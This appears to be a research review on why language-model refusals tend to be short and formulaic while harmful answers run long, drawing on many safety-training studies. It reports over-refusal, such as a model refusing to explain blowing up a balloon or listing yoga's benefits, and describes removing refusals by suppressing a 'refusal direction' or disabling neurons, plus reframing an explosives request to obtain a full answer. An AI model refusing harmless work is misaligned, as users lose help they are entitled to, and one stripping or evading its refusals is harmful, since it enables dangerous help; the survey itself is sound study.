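# Why AI refusals are short and formulaic while harmful answers are long, and whether safety training is the cause

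## The pattern, and what it would mean for safety training to cause it

Large language models generate text by predicting what comes next. Companies that offer them as chat assistants train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons, fraud or violence. A refusal declines to provide what the user asked for, compliance provides it, and harmful compliance is compliance with a harmful request. Many safety-trained models refuse in one stock sentence, but when they give a harmful answer, it can fill a page. A natural guess is that safety training causes this contrast. Testing that guess requires distinguishing the several parts of the contrast and the several stages of training at which developers can add safety examples.

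### Three replies to one kind of request

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, an OpenAI paper by Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), shows how o3, one of the company's reasoning models, responded to two versions of a request for help setting off an explosive. Both versions asked for the same technical details and a concise reply. o3 answered the malicious-sounding version with a single sentence, apologizing and saying it could not help. It answered the other, which read like an engineering exercise, in full, with calculations and a table of recommended parts.

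Refusals can also be long. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on refusals that followed a common pattern. When they asked it how to blow up a house, the reply opened with an apology and a statement that the model could not help. It then covered the model's helpful purpose, the need for a safe and positive environment, and the possible consequences, with very little about houses. When they asked how to blow up a balloon, the reply opened in almost the same words. This second reply is a false refusal, meaning it refuses a harmless request, in this case because the request resembles a harmful one.

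The three replies show that short refusals, formulaic refusals and long compliance are separate properties, though people tend to conflate them. One reply is enough to see that a refusal is short. A refusal is formulaic if its wording hardly changes from one request to another, whatever its length, so detecting this requires many refusals. The o3 sentence is both short and formulaic, while the house reply is formulaic but not short. Long compliance is a property of answers, and a developer could change everything about how a model refuses without changing the length of its answers.

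Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, measured formulaic wording directly. They gave 1,000 harmful and 1,000 ordinary requests to two safety-trained models and counted how often replies began with the same five words. The most common opening accounted for about 1% of replies to the ordinary requests and over 20% of replies to the harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information". This count covers only the refusal prefix, the opening words of a refusal, but the full replies to harmful requests also overlapped more with one another than the full replies to ordinary requests did.

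Kim and Kim divide a refusal into the refusal statement, which declines the request, and the rationale, which explains why. Developers also distinguish a hard refusal, which contains only a brief apology and a statement of inability, from a soft refusal, which adapts to the request with reasons, sympathy or alternatives. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with safe-completion, a method that rewards giving as much help as the safety policy allows. GPT-5 then gave a long soft refusal to the engineering version of the explosives request, and much of it was specific to that request.

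The border between refusal and compliance is not sharp, and studies draw it differently. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react to refusals, uses five kinds of reply: direct refusal, refusal with an explanation, redirection, partial compliance (general information that nobody could act on) and full compliance. For its user study, it counts only full compliance as compliance. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) judge whether the reply delivers the requested output fully, in recognisable part, or not at all, and ignore any statement in the reply about what it is doing. The choice of scheme affects any comparison of lengths, because a long but vague answer raises the average length of refusals under one scheme but not the other.

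### How training shapes a reply

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which typically has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*), then picks one and adds it to the text. The reply ends when the model picks a special end token, so unless someone sets a cap, the same process determines both the wording and the length. A refusal is short when the end token becomes likely after the first sentence.

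Training changes these probabilities in stages. The first stage, pretraining, adjusts the model's numerical weights so that it better predicts each next token in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. The result is a base model, which has not yet been tuned to act as an assistant. Barolo explains that a base model treats an instruction as text to continue rather than as a command to carry out.

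Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Developers collect requests with example replies and train the model to reproduce the replies. For a request $x$ and an example reply made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, training lowers the quantity

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to each token of the example, given the request and the tokens before it. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies this formula to a mixture of ordinary examples and harmful requests paired with refusals. The sum runs over the actual words of the example. A model that trains on refusals therefore learns their phrasing and their stopping point along with the decision to refuse, even if the person who wrote them cared only about the decision.

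Examples show the assistant how to reply, but they do not rank one reply against another. To get rankings, developers have people or other models compare replies, and they use the comparisons to train a reward model, which can score any reply. During reinforcement learning, the assistant writes its own replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. No one specifies the wording at this stage, but if the scores favour a certain length or tone, the assistant's replies shift towards it.

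Direct preference optimisation learns the same preferences with less computation because it needs no separate reward model. As Türkoğlu (2026) describes it in *Large Language Models*, the method trains the assistant directly on pairs of replies to favour the preferred one over the rejected one, while limiting how far the assistant moves from a fixed reference model.

These later stages can be small compared with pretraining. By Türkoğlu's figures, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT models, an early set of OpenAI assistants, together took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. A small stage can still change behaviour a good deal. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, a training mixture with about 5% refusal examples is often enough to produce safe replies to about 95% of toxic requests.

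### Where safety examples come in

Safety training here means any training after pretraining meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a model whose makers published their training data, lists about 90,000 safety prompts among the 2.27 million used to fine-tune its smaller reasoning model, or roughly 4%. Its direct preference optimisation data contain about 11,900 more. OpenAI's method, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, uses safety examples in supervised fine-tuning and again in reinforcement learning.

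In preference data, a refusal can be the preferred reply to a harmful request. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes two sources for these refusals. Human-written refusals inflated the refusal rate and made the model forget other abilities, so the developers had the model generate its own, which did not have those effects. The decision to refuse was the same in both cases but the text differed, which is some reason to expect that the wording of safety examples matters as well as their number.

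Developers can also introduce safety material before fine-tuning. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mid-Training*, added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which base models trained on reasoning about harmful and ordinary requests together. In three Qwen3 models, this lowered the average success rate of harmful requests by 72% to 81% before any fine-tuning. The paper also notes that other researchers now include safety data in pretraining. A model that its makers call "base" may therefore have been trained on a fair amount of safety material, which is a problem for one of the tests below.

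### Four things "a property of safety training" could mean

The strongest version of the claim is that every safety-trained model shows the pattern, so one safety-trained model with long or varied refusals would disprove it. Li and colleagues gave the same 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and classified the reasons in the replies that did not comply. Overall, 23% of the refusals gave no reason, but the share varied widely between models. It was 92% for GPT-4o, 77% and 68% for two Llama 3.1 models, and less than half for each of the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals. A language model did the labelling, and on reasons it agreed with human coders in 72 of 77 test cases, so a gap this wide is unlikely to be a labelling error. A refusal that gives a reason can still be short or formulaic, but the bare one-line refusal is not universal. The three models that mostly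 gave no reason were older releases, and Li and colleagues suggest cruder safety training as one explanation.

A weaker claim is that the pattern is absent without safety training. It would gain support if a model with no safety training never refused, or refused at length and differently each time, and lose support if the model's refusals were short and formulaic. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, found that base models do refuse some harmful requests, so their refusals can be checked for the pattern. But these models may have learned to refuse from the output of safety-trained ones. Recent pretraining text may contain ChatGPT transcripts that include refusals, and commenters on the post pointed out that the makers of Qwen2 had used earlier Qwen models to write some of its pretraining data. Kissane and colleagues included LLaMA 1 because its pretraining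 data predate ChatGPT.

Some developers train "helpful-only" models, which *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026) describes as models trained to comply with all requests regardless of harm. Comparing their harmful answers with those of safety-trained models is another way to test whether safety training makes such answers long. If the answers are equally long, safety training is not the cause. Helpful-only models are of little use for studying the form of refusals, because they are trained not to refuse.

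The pattern could also follow from particular choices within safety training, such as which example refusals the developers used or what they rewarded. An experiment can test this by changing one choice and holding everything else fixed. If refusals then become longer or more varied, that choice was responsible; otherwise it was not. Yuan and colleagues built two models this way, with the same architecture, pretraining data and training recipe except for the safety method. Their other comparison, o3 against GPT-5, is closer to what users meet but much weaker as a test of cause, because those two models also differ in architecture, data and general ability. Kim and Kim fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, and varied whether each safety reply contained the refusal statement, the rationale or both.

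Finally, the pattern might come from the requests themselves and appear with or without safety training, since a set of instructions takes more words than a refusal. Evidence for this would include harmful answers that are no longer than answers to harmless requests of the same type, a gap between answers and refusals that shrinks when the harmful request needs only a short answer, and similarly brief refusals from people or from models that decline for an unrelated reason, such as lacking a tool. If models of similar ability refused the same request, some at length and others briefly, that would count against this explanation, at least for why refusals are short.

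Formulaic wording is harder to attribute to the request. Zhang and colleagues drew their harmful and ordinary requests from the same dataset, and they conclude that refusals' reliance on a few openings is a property of "the safety behavior, not of the prompts". The comparison does not fully settle this, because refusals all do the same thing while ordinary answers do many, so some repetition is likely in any large collection of refusals. A better control would compare refusals of harmful requests with refusals of harmless ones.

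More than one of these claims can be true, because each may apply to a different property. For example, the request could explain why harmful answers are long, while the choice of training examples explains why refusals use stock wording. Evidence about one property does not apply to the others without a separate argument.

### The proposed causes

Researchers and developers have pointed to six possible causes, and several could operate at once.

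- What the user asked for may take many words to supply and few to decline.
- The pretraining text may contain so many short, conventional ways of saying no that a model picks up the habit before any safety training.
- Companies may write style rules that ask for brief refusals, and then train models to follow the rules.
- The refusals in the fine-tuning examples may share a template, which the model learns to reproduce.
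- Reward models may give a short refusal full marks while favouring long answers elsewhere, partly through length bias, the tendency of human or automatic judges to score longer replies higher for their length alone.
- Training may take a shortcut and change mainly the first few words of a reply, because a refusal prefix is usually enough to steer the rest.

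## How large the difference is, and how much of it the request explains

The simplest proposed cause is the request itself. A request for instructions or an essay can take hundreds of words to fulfill but only one sentence to refuse, so some gap in length would appear however the model was trained. How much of the difference this explains depends on how repetitive refusals are, how long they run, and whether the gap is wider for harmful requests than for harmless ones.

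### How repetitive refusals are

To compare openings, Zhang and colleagues gave requests from BeaverTails, a public dataset labelled for harm, to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their figures for the most common five-word opening, about 1% against over 20%, cover all replies, including any that complied with a harmful instruction. The share among refusals alone was probably higher.

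The contrast that Zhang and colleagues found depends on counting five words, and it appears only because many refusals still match at the fifth. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports just the first token of replies to open-ended questions about biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity. "I" opened most of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals and almost none of its answers, but the other replies were concentrated too, with 31% beginning with "The" and 28% with "To". Some of that concentration comes from pooling ten replies to each question, but one word is still too few to tell a stock phrase from ordinary English.

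An opening is a small part of a reply, so Zhang and colleagues also computed a score for whole replies, called self-BLEU. It builds on BLEU, a score from machine translation research that measures how much of a text also appears in one or more reference texts. Let $p_n$ be the share of the text's $n$-word sequences that occur in a reference. The usual version combines sequences of one to four words:

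$$\text{BLEU} = b\,(p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $b$ lowers the score of a text that is shorter than its references, and otherwise equals 1. Self-BLEU is the average score of the replies in a collection, with each reply scored against all the others. It ranges from 0 for replies with no wording in common to 1 for identical replies.

The refusals "I cannot help with that request" and "I cannot help with this request" share 5 of their 6 words, 3 of their 5 word pairs, 2 of their 4 three-word sequences and 1 of their 3 four-word sequences. The first refusal's score against the second is $(5/6 \times 3/5 \times 2/4 \times 1/3)^{1/4}$, or about 0.54.

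Zhang and colleagues used a score of 0.5 as the threshold between varied and repetitive wording. They chose it because it separated replies they already knew to be varied from refusals they already knew to be repetitive. Replies to harmful instructions scored significantly higher than replies to ordinary ones. Because of how the threshold was chosen, that difference is better evidence than the fact that one set of replies crossed 0.5.

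Self-BLEU also depends partly on length. A five-word stock opening makes up a third of a 15-word refusal but only about 1% of a 400-word answer, so short replies can score higher even if everything after the opening varies. Length does not affect the count of openings in this way.

Models with the most uniform refusals do not write the shortest ones. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Self and Cross-Model Distillation for LLMs*, gave nine models 510 prompts that a model should decline, and listed each model's three most common openings. These covered 60% of GPT-4o's replies and 93% of Claude 3 Opus's, though most of the openings were two or three words long, which raises the percentages. The three models with the most uniform openings were Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Vicuna, an open model, and their direct refusals were also the longest on average. If a single cause made refusals both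 short and repetitive, these models' refusals should have been among the shortest, although nine models is a small sample.

Some models repeat whole replies. In their comparison of 16 models, Li, Wang and colleagues examined 144 GPT-4o refusals that gave no reason, and 72% consisted of the same sentence, which contained an apology and a statement of inability. Refusals without a reason made up the great majority of GPT-4o's refusals, but only 23% of those from the newer GPT-5 and 9% of those from GPT-5.3.

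### How long refusals are

Zhang and colleagues measured the length of 998 refusals, which ran from 6 to 95 words. The refusals came from three versions of Llama-3-8B that the researchers had fine-tuned on different safety examples, not from the two models in the comparison of openings. Refusals from the three versions averaged 17, 26 and 71 words. The 95-word maximum is almost certainly too low, because the researchers stopped every reply at 100 tokens, roughly 75 to 95 English words, and the most verbose version had trained on safety examples that averaged 117 words.

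*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) includes a much longer refusal. When asked how to break into someone's house, Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older Meta model, wrote 325 tokens, or around 240 words. The reply began "I cannot fulfill your request" and went on to discuss the model's programming and ethics. Its opening was formulaic despite its length, since 96.1% of this model's replies to a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

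That refusal was longer than usual for Llama-2, but the model's replies to risky questions were usually long. In *Do-Not-Answer*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) asked six models 939 such questions. On questions about illegal activities, GPT-4's replies averaged 12 words, Claude's 16, ChatGPT's 27 and Llama-2-7B-Chat's 144. These averages include both refusals and answers, but Llama-2 followed risky instructions least often of the six, so harmful answers are unlikely to explain its long replies.

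Models also differ in how much they say beyond the refusal itself. *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduces a safety method called SafeSwitch and, for comparison, uses GPT-4 to classify the refusals of four unmodified models as hard or soft. Soft refusals made up 33% of refusals for both Llama-3.1-8B and Yi-1.5-9B, 95% for Qwen2.5-7B and 96% for Ministral-8B.

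Differences in which requests the models refused probably don't fully explain why some gave more soft refusals. Yi and Qwen failed to refuse almost the same share of one set of harmful requests (72% and 73%), yet their shares of soft refusals were 33% and 95%. Qwen2.5-7B is also one of the two models in which Zhang and colleagues found repetitive openings, so a refusal can evidently start with a stock phrase and still include an explanation.

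Refusals also vary widely in length. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) examines 8,650 human-labeled examples from datasets used to train models. The replies averaged 377 characters, perhaps 65 words, with a standard deviation of 491. Because lengths can't be negative, a standard deviation larger than the mean suggests many short refusals and a few very long ones. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that average refusal length differed significantly between models, and also between some of the demographic groups named in the harmful requests.

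### Comparing harmful and harmless requests

The difference in length between refusals and answers may have nothing to do with harm. To find out, a researcher could sort a model's replies by whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused, then compare the average lengths. The numbers in this table are invented to show how the comparison works.

| Invented average length, in words | Refused | Answered | Gap |
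|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 25 | 380 | 355 |
| Harmless request | 30 | 400 | 370 |

To interpret the 355-word gap for harmful requests, we need to compare it with the 370-word gap for harmless ones. The difference is $355 - 370 = -15$ words. The gap is no larger when the request is harmful, so these numbers would not be evidence of an effect specific to harm.

Different averages would support different explanations. If refusals of harmless requests averaged 150 words, the gap between answers and refusals would fall to 250 words for harmless requests, and the extra 105 words in the gap for harmful requests would come from unusually short refusals. If harmful answers averaged 600 words instead, the gap would be 205 words larger for harmful requests than for harmless ones, and the length of the harmful answers would need explaining.

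The hardest cell to fill is the one for refusals of harmless requests. False refusals are easy to collect, but they probably result from the same safety training as refusals of harmful requests. If that training makes all refusals short, false refusals will be short too, so the two gaps will match and wrongly suggest that safety training is not the cause. Refusals for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a missing file or tool, are a better control, though an imperfect one, since developers may also have fine-tuned the model on examples of declining those requests.

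The cell for harmful answers has a different problem, because models refuse some kinds of request more often than others. Across the 16 models that Li, Wang and colleagues tested, 95% of requests about violent crimes were refused, but only 47% of requests for specialised advice were. A collection of harmful answers will therefore contain a lot of advice, which may call for long replies anyway. Ideally, a comparison would use refusals and harmful answers to the same requests.

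No published study appears to report lengths for all four cells. Li, Liu and colleagues come closest, with average lengths for the two cells that cover harmful requests. They separate direct refusals from refusals that go on to offer analysis or advice. The "all refusals" column below averages the two kinds, weighted by the number of each.

| Average length of reply | Direct refusals | All refusals | Full answers |
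|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 130 | 348 | 1,739 |
| GPT-4o | 153 | 477 | 1,985 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 172 | 426 | 1,982 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 436 | 500 | 1,018 |
| Vicuna-13B | 549 | 645 | 1,041 |

The paper does not state its unit of length, but it is probably characters. GPT-4's replies averaged 449 overall. If these are characters, that is about 75 words, close to the 63 words Wang and colleagues found for GPT-4 on a similar set of questions.

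In all nine models, full answers were longer on average than direct refusals. The ratio ranged from about 13 to 1 for GPT-4 to about 2 to 1 for Vicuna-13B. GPT-4's ratio falls to 5 to 1 if refusals that offer advice are also counted. The averages for full answers are rough because each is based on only 20 to 51 replies.

The harmless half of the table would not be hard to measure. XSTest, a test set with 250 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts, can produce replies for all four cells. Zhang and colleagues used it, as did *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), and both report how often models refused. Average lengths for the same replies would fill the table, but the cell for refused harmless prompts would contain few replies. The models in Zhang and colleagues' test refused 8% to 10% of the harmless prompts, or 20 to 24 per model,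 and all of these are false refusals.

Without those numbers, the request is still a good explanation for why harmful answers are long. Full answers to harmful requests are long in every model measured, as expected of replies that supply instructions or essays. No published work shows that they are longer than comparable harmless answers.

The request explains less about the length of refusals. Declining takes only a sentence, so a refusal can be short, but it doesn't have to be. When GPT-4 and Llama-2 received the same questions about illegal activities, Llama-2's replies were twelve times as long, so something about the models themselves must account for the difference. The topic does make some difference within a model. GPT-4's replies averaged 12 words on illegal activities and 117 on questions that invite false or misleading information.

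The request also doesn't explain the stock wording. GPT-4o used the same sentence in most of the refusals where it gave no reason, although there are many ways to decline in a dozen words and nothing about a request for malware or a forged document calls for one particular sentence.

### How the measurements can mislead

Many studies find refusals by searching replies for stock phrases. The list in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), for example, includes "i cannot", "as an ai" and "my purpose". This method is circular for a study of wording, because the refusals it finds will look formulaic even if the model also refuses in many other ways. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in their count of openings by including every reply to a harmful instruction.

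Phrase searches can also overcount or undercount refusals. Undercounting is a growing problem because the stock phrases have changed. Li, Wang and colleagues found that more than 90% of refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 included an apology, compared with 0% to 4% for models from early 2026. A list built around "I'm sorry" would miss most of the newer refusals. It would also miss partial compliance as *Let Them Down Easy!* defines it, because those replies contain no explicit refusal.

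The opposite error is to count a reply as a refusal because it starts like one, even though it then answers. Li, Liu and colleagues found 27 such replies from GPT-4o, with an average length of 1,845. Counting them as direct refusals would raise the average length of GPT-4o's direct refusals from 153 to 304.

A change in tone can also look like a change in behaviour. The warmth study counted 633 matches to a list of refusal phrases in one Llama model's replies to a set of medical questions. A version trained to sound warm had 50 matches, and one trained to sound cold had 710. The warm version may have refused less, or it may have declined in words that were not on the list.

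Reading each reply solves part of this, but some replies have no obvious label. *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2023) initially planned to sort ChatGPT's replies into refusals and compliance. After a review of more than 2,000 replies, it concluded that they lay on a continuum, and it used eight categories before merging these back into two. In the study of selective refusal, annotators agreed on only 49% of replies in the partial-refusal category. Those replies can be long, so how they are labelled affects the average length of both refusals and answers.

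Token limits distort length more directly. A limit cuts only the long replies, so it makes answers and refusals look more alike in length. A 100-token limit would cut the 380-word and 400-word answers in the invented table to about 75 words each, reducing the gaps from 355 and 370 words to about 50 and 45. A limit can also hide differences between refusals. The 100-token limit that Zhang and colleagues used would have cut Llama-2's 325-token refusal to less than a third of its length.

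The last difficulty concerns harmful answers. Researchers usually have a language model judge whether a reply is harmful, and some scoring schemes reward detail. StrongREJECT, a widely used scheme, rates whether the reply refuses ($f$, 0 or 1), how convincing it is ($c$, from 1 to 5) and how specific it is ($s$, from 1 to 5), and combines them as

$$H = \frac{(1-f)(c+s-2)}{8}$$

A refusal always scores 0. If two answers are equally convincing ($c = 4$), a vague one ($s = 2$) scores 0.5 and a detailed one ($s = 5$) scores 0.875. Detail usually takes more words, so a study that counts only high-scoring replies as harmful compliance will tend to select long ones, and may then report that harmful compliance is long.

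The average length of harmful replies can depend heavily on the threshold for counting a reply as harmful. Zhang and colleagues used a similar scheme to rate the harmful detail in replies from a base model. At a specificity of 3 or more, 27.5% of the replies counted as giving usable harmful content, but only 6.5% did at 4 or more. An average based on the stricter threshold would therefore leave out about three quarters of the replies that passed the looser one. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* also labels replies as harmful if they only begin to comply or repeat the request. These may be very short, which would lower the average.

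Zhang and colleagues checked whether length affects how a judge scores refusals. For each harmful prompt in a set, they gave the judge a terse refusal and a padded one with no extra content, and both kinds received the safest score. Among their 998 real refusals, the longer ones scored as slightly more harmful, with a correlation of 0.21, but 96% of those refusals had the safest score, which left little room for a difference to appear. The check covered only refusals, so it does not rule out a preference for detail when the judge scores harmful answers.

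## How models refuse before safety training

The request does little to explain why refusals are short and formulaic, so the next possible cause is pretraining. If models learn short, conventional refusals from pretraining text, base models should already refuse that way.

### Base models do refuse

Kissane and colleagues compared three base models with their chat versions. The base models were Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's LLaMA 1 7B. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of weights. For LLaMA 1, the chat version was Vicuna 7B. They gave each model 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. On average, the base models refused 48% of them and the chat models refused 90%.

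A base model only continues text, so the researchers presented each instruction as part of a conversation and ended with a label for the assistant's turn, making an assistant's reply the natural continuation. For Qwen, the format used by its chat version worked. Gemma mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense until the researchers adjusted the labels. For LLaMA 1, they left out Vicuna's usual introduction, which describes a helpful AI assistant, so that the description could not influence LLaMA 1's replies.

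They counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a common refusal phrase, such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Base models probably use other wording for refusals more often than chat models do, so 48% may underestimate how often they refuse. Nearly half of the base models' replies opened with a phrase from a short list, so these models already had some stock openings before tuning, though the score can't show whether one opening dominates.

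### Short before tuning, long afterwards

LLaMA 1 is the most informative of the three models because its pretraining text predates ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful instructions. Kissane and colleagues describe many of its refusals as short, blunt statements, while Vicuna's contained long, moralising explanations. LLaMA 1 also produced statements that it did not understand the request or could not do it, which they call "incompetent refusals". Many refusals from the two newer base models read much like those of a chat model.

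Vicuna's refusals were longer than LLaMA 1's, but they should have been shorter if tuning is what makes refusals short. Refusals can therefore be short before safety training, and tuning can make them longer. This fits the measurements by Li, Liu and colleagues, in which Vicuna's direct refusals were among the longest of nine models.

This comparison covers only one pair of models, and the researchers judged the replies by reading them rather than by counting words. LLaMA 1 was also a weak model that sometimes just repeated the instruction, so it may have refused briefly because it could not sustain an explanation. Vicuna had been through all of its tuning, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of safety examples from the effect of learning to chat. Safety training may still have shortened the refusals of other models. GPT-4, whose refusals are among the shortest, has no publicly released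 base version to compare.

The comparison provides less evidence about formulaic wording, because blunt refusals could still all be different and nobody has reported how much LLaMA 1's refusals overlap. Vicuna's openings were among the most uniform in Li, Liu and colleagues' comparison, so tuning may have made refusals both longer and more standardised.

### Where the refusals could have come from

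Commenters on the post questioned whether the newer models were untouched by safety work. Besides the possibility of ChatGPT transcripts in the data, they pointed out that Google had filtered Gemma 2's pretraining text to reduce unsafe utterances. One commenter suggested that removing harmful answers makes refusals the most likely continuation of a harmful request, but withdrew this as the main explanation after considering LLaMA 1. Commenters also suspected that Alibaba had mixed examples of instructions and replies into Qwen 1.5's pretraining, as it did for Qwen2.

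In response, the authors tested Pythia 12B, an open model trained on the Pile, a public dataset from 2020, which predates ChatGPT. It refused 13% of the harmful requests, though it often wrote nonsense. When they added Vicuna's usual introduction, it refused all of them, though many of the refusals were incompetent. A base model can therefore refuse without having trained on text from ChatGPT. But one introduction raised the rate from 13% to 100%, so a single refusal rate for a base model doesn't mean much.

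The introduction describes an AI assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers, and doesn't mention harm or safety. A base model continues a conversation as it predicts the characters would speak, and a polite assistant may be a character that declines harmful requests. One commenter expected a "henchman" character to be much less scrupulous. One author's simpler guess was that sentences like "Sorry, I can't help with that. I don't know how to" are extremely common on the internet. That would explain why LLaMA 1's refusals are short and often include claims of incompetence.

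Later studies confirm that base models refuse but disagree about how often. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports refusal rates of 48% for Llama-3-8B, 35% for Qwen2.5-7B and 16% for a Mistral model on requests from BeaverTails. The Mistral model may not be a base model. The paper's appendices label it as the instruction-tuned version, which the researchers used in their training experiments because the base version did not reliably follow the instruction format. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the rates were 55% for Llama, 61% for Qwen and 36% for Mistral, so whether Llama or Qwen refuses more often depends on the test.

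*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a refusal rate of only 21% for Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of Llama-3-8B, and 99% after supervised fine-tuning. These rates count only replies that began with refusal keywords, whereas Yu and colleagues also counted other direct ways of declining in their BeaverTails test.

| Base model | Harmful requests refused | Study |
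|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B (average) | 48% | Kissane and colleagues |
| Pythia 12B | 13%, or 100% with Vicuna's introduction | Kissane and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B | 48% and 55% on two tests | Yu and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35% and 61% on two tests | Yu and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% | Du and colleagues |

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found that the base version of OLMo, an open model, rarely refused, while all four later released versions it examined refused nearly all of the selected prompts. So pretraining can produce refusals, but not reliably, and most of the consistency that users see comes from tuning.

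### Refusals added to pretraining on purpose

Pretraining can include safety training if developers add refusals to the pretraining text. Maini, Goyal and colleagues did this in *Safety Pretraining* (2025) for a model with 1.7 billion weights. They took web pages that a classifier had scored as clearly or highly unsafe and had a language model turn each into a dialogue in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other refuses. To vary the dialogues, they replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names and with roles such as student and teacher.

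The instructions for these dialogues required the speaker to acknowledge the request without judging the person, state that they could not fulfill it, briefly explain the problem, suggest an alternative where appropriate and remain respectful. These soft refusals are much longer than a bare apology, but they share a fixed order of parts, so a model could learn from them to refuse at some length and still sound formulaic.

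Maini and colleagues also filtered and rewrote harmful web text, added articles on ethics and tagged unsafe passages. With these measures combined, the share of harmful completions from the base model fell from 44% to 11%. In a separate comparison, they added the measures one at a time and tested each model after safety tuning followed by further training on maths problems. Adding the refusal dialogues lowered the rate of harmful replies from 33.6% to 25.1%. These figures show that written refusals in pretraining can affect whether a model gives harmful help, but they don't measure the wording or length of its refusals.

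A recent base model that refuses politely and gives reasons might therefore have learned this from ordinary web text, another model's transcripts, or dialogues its developers wrote for the purpose. LLaMA 1 and Pythia are better evidence about ordinary text because they are older, but they are much less capable than current models.

### The refusal direction

Studies of what happens inside a model also suggest that pretraining supplies part of the ability to refuse. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers, known as activations. Researchers can treat such a list as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for an arrow associated with refusal. They averaged a model's activations over harmful instructions, did the same for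 harmless ones, and subtracted:

$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}$$

The result, $r$, is the refusal direction, a pattern of activity that is stronger when the request is harmful. The researchers found one in each of 13 chat models, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion weights. Strengthening the pattern made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Suppressing the pattern made models refuse far fewer harmful requests. Together, these effects show that the pattern helps cause refusal.

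To see whether this pattern predates tuning, Arditi and colleagues took the direction from a chat model and looked for it in the corresponding base model. They used cosine similarity, which measures how closely two arrows point the same way:

$$\cos(x, r) = \frac{x \cdot r}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert r \rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. In all four pairs of models the researchers examined, the base model's activations, like the chat model's, were much more similar to the refusal direction on harmful instructions than on harmless ones. They concluded that safety fine-tuning reuses a representation that already exists in the base model. They also assumed that base models do not refuse harmful requests, which Kissane and colleagues later showed to be wrong.

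Kissane and colleagues also intervened in the base models. Strengthening the refusal direction raised refusals of harmful requests to over 88%. Suppressing it nearly eliminated refusals in the two newer models, Qwen and Gemma, but did not work in LLaMA 1. Tuning therefore seems to have reinforced a mechanism that Qwen and Gemma already used. It may have changed the mechanism more in LLaMA 1, though that model's general weakness could also explain the difference.

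Yu and colleagues looked for individual neurons instead of a direction. In each model they identified a group, under 1% of the neurons searched, that could produce refusals without the others in that search. Disabling the group cut refusals on HarmBench from 55% to zero in Llama-3-8B and from 61% to under 1% in Qwen2.5-7B. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen neurons also reduced the rates, to 38% and 23%, so not all of the drop was specific to refusal. Repeated searches of the same model found groups that overlapped by only about 26%, so the group is not unique. The researchers selected the neurons using written examples of refusals, so the refusals a group produces are poor evidence of how the base model would naturally phrase one.

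Du and colleagues found evidence that the refusal direction does not simply carry over from the base model to the chat model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions calculated before and after tuning had very low cosine similarity. Strengthening the instruction-tuned model's own direction made it refuse every harmless request in the test, while strengthening the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. Noise in the estimates is unlikely to explain the low similarity, because *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports similarities above 0.9 between repeated estimates of the direction in the same model, for both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

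These results are compatible if the base model already represents harm and tuning makes refusal depend on that representation in a new way. The chat model's direction would then still pick out harmful requests in the base model, but the base model's own direction would not control refusals in the chat model. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that what they call a refusal direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead. If so, finding it in a base model shows that the model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but not that it tends to refuse them.

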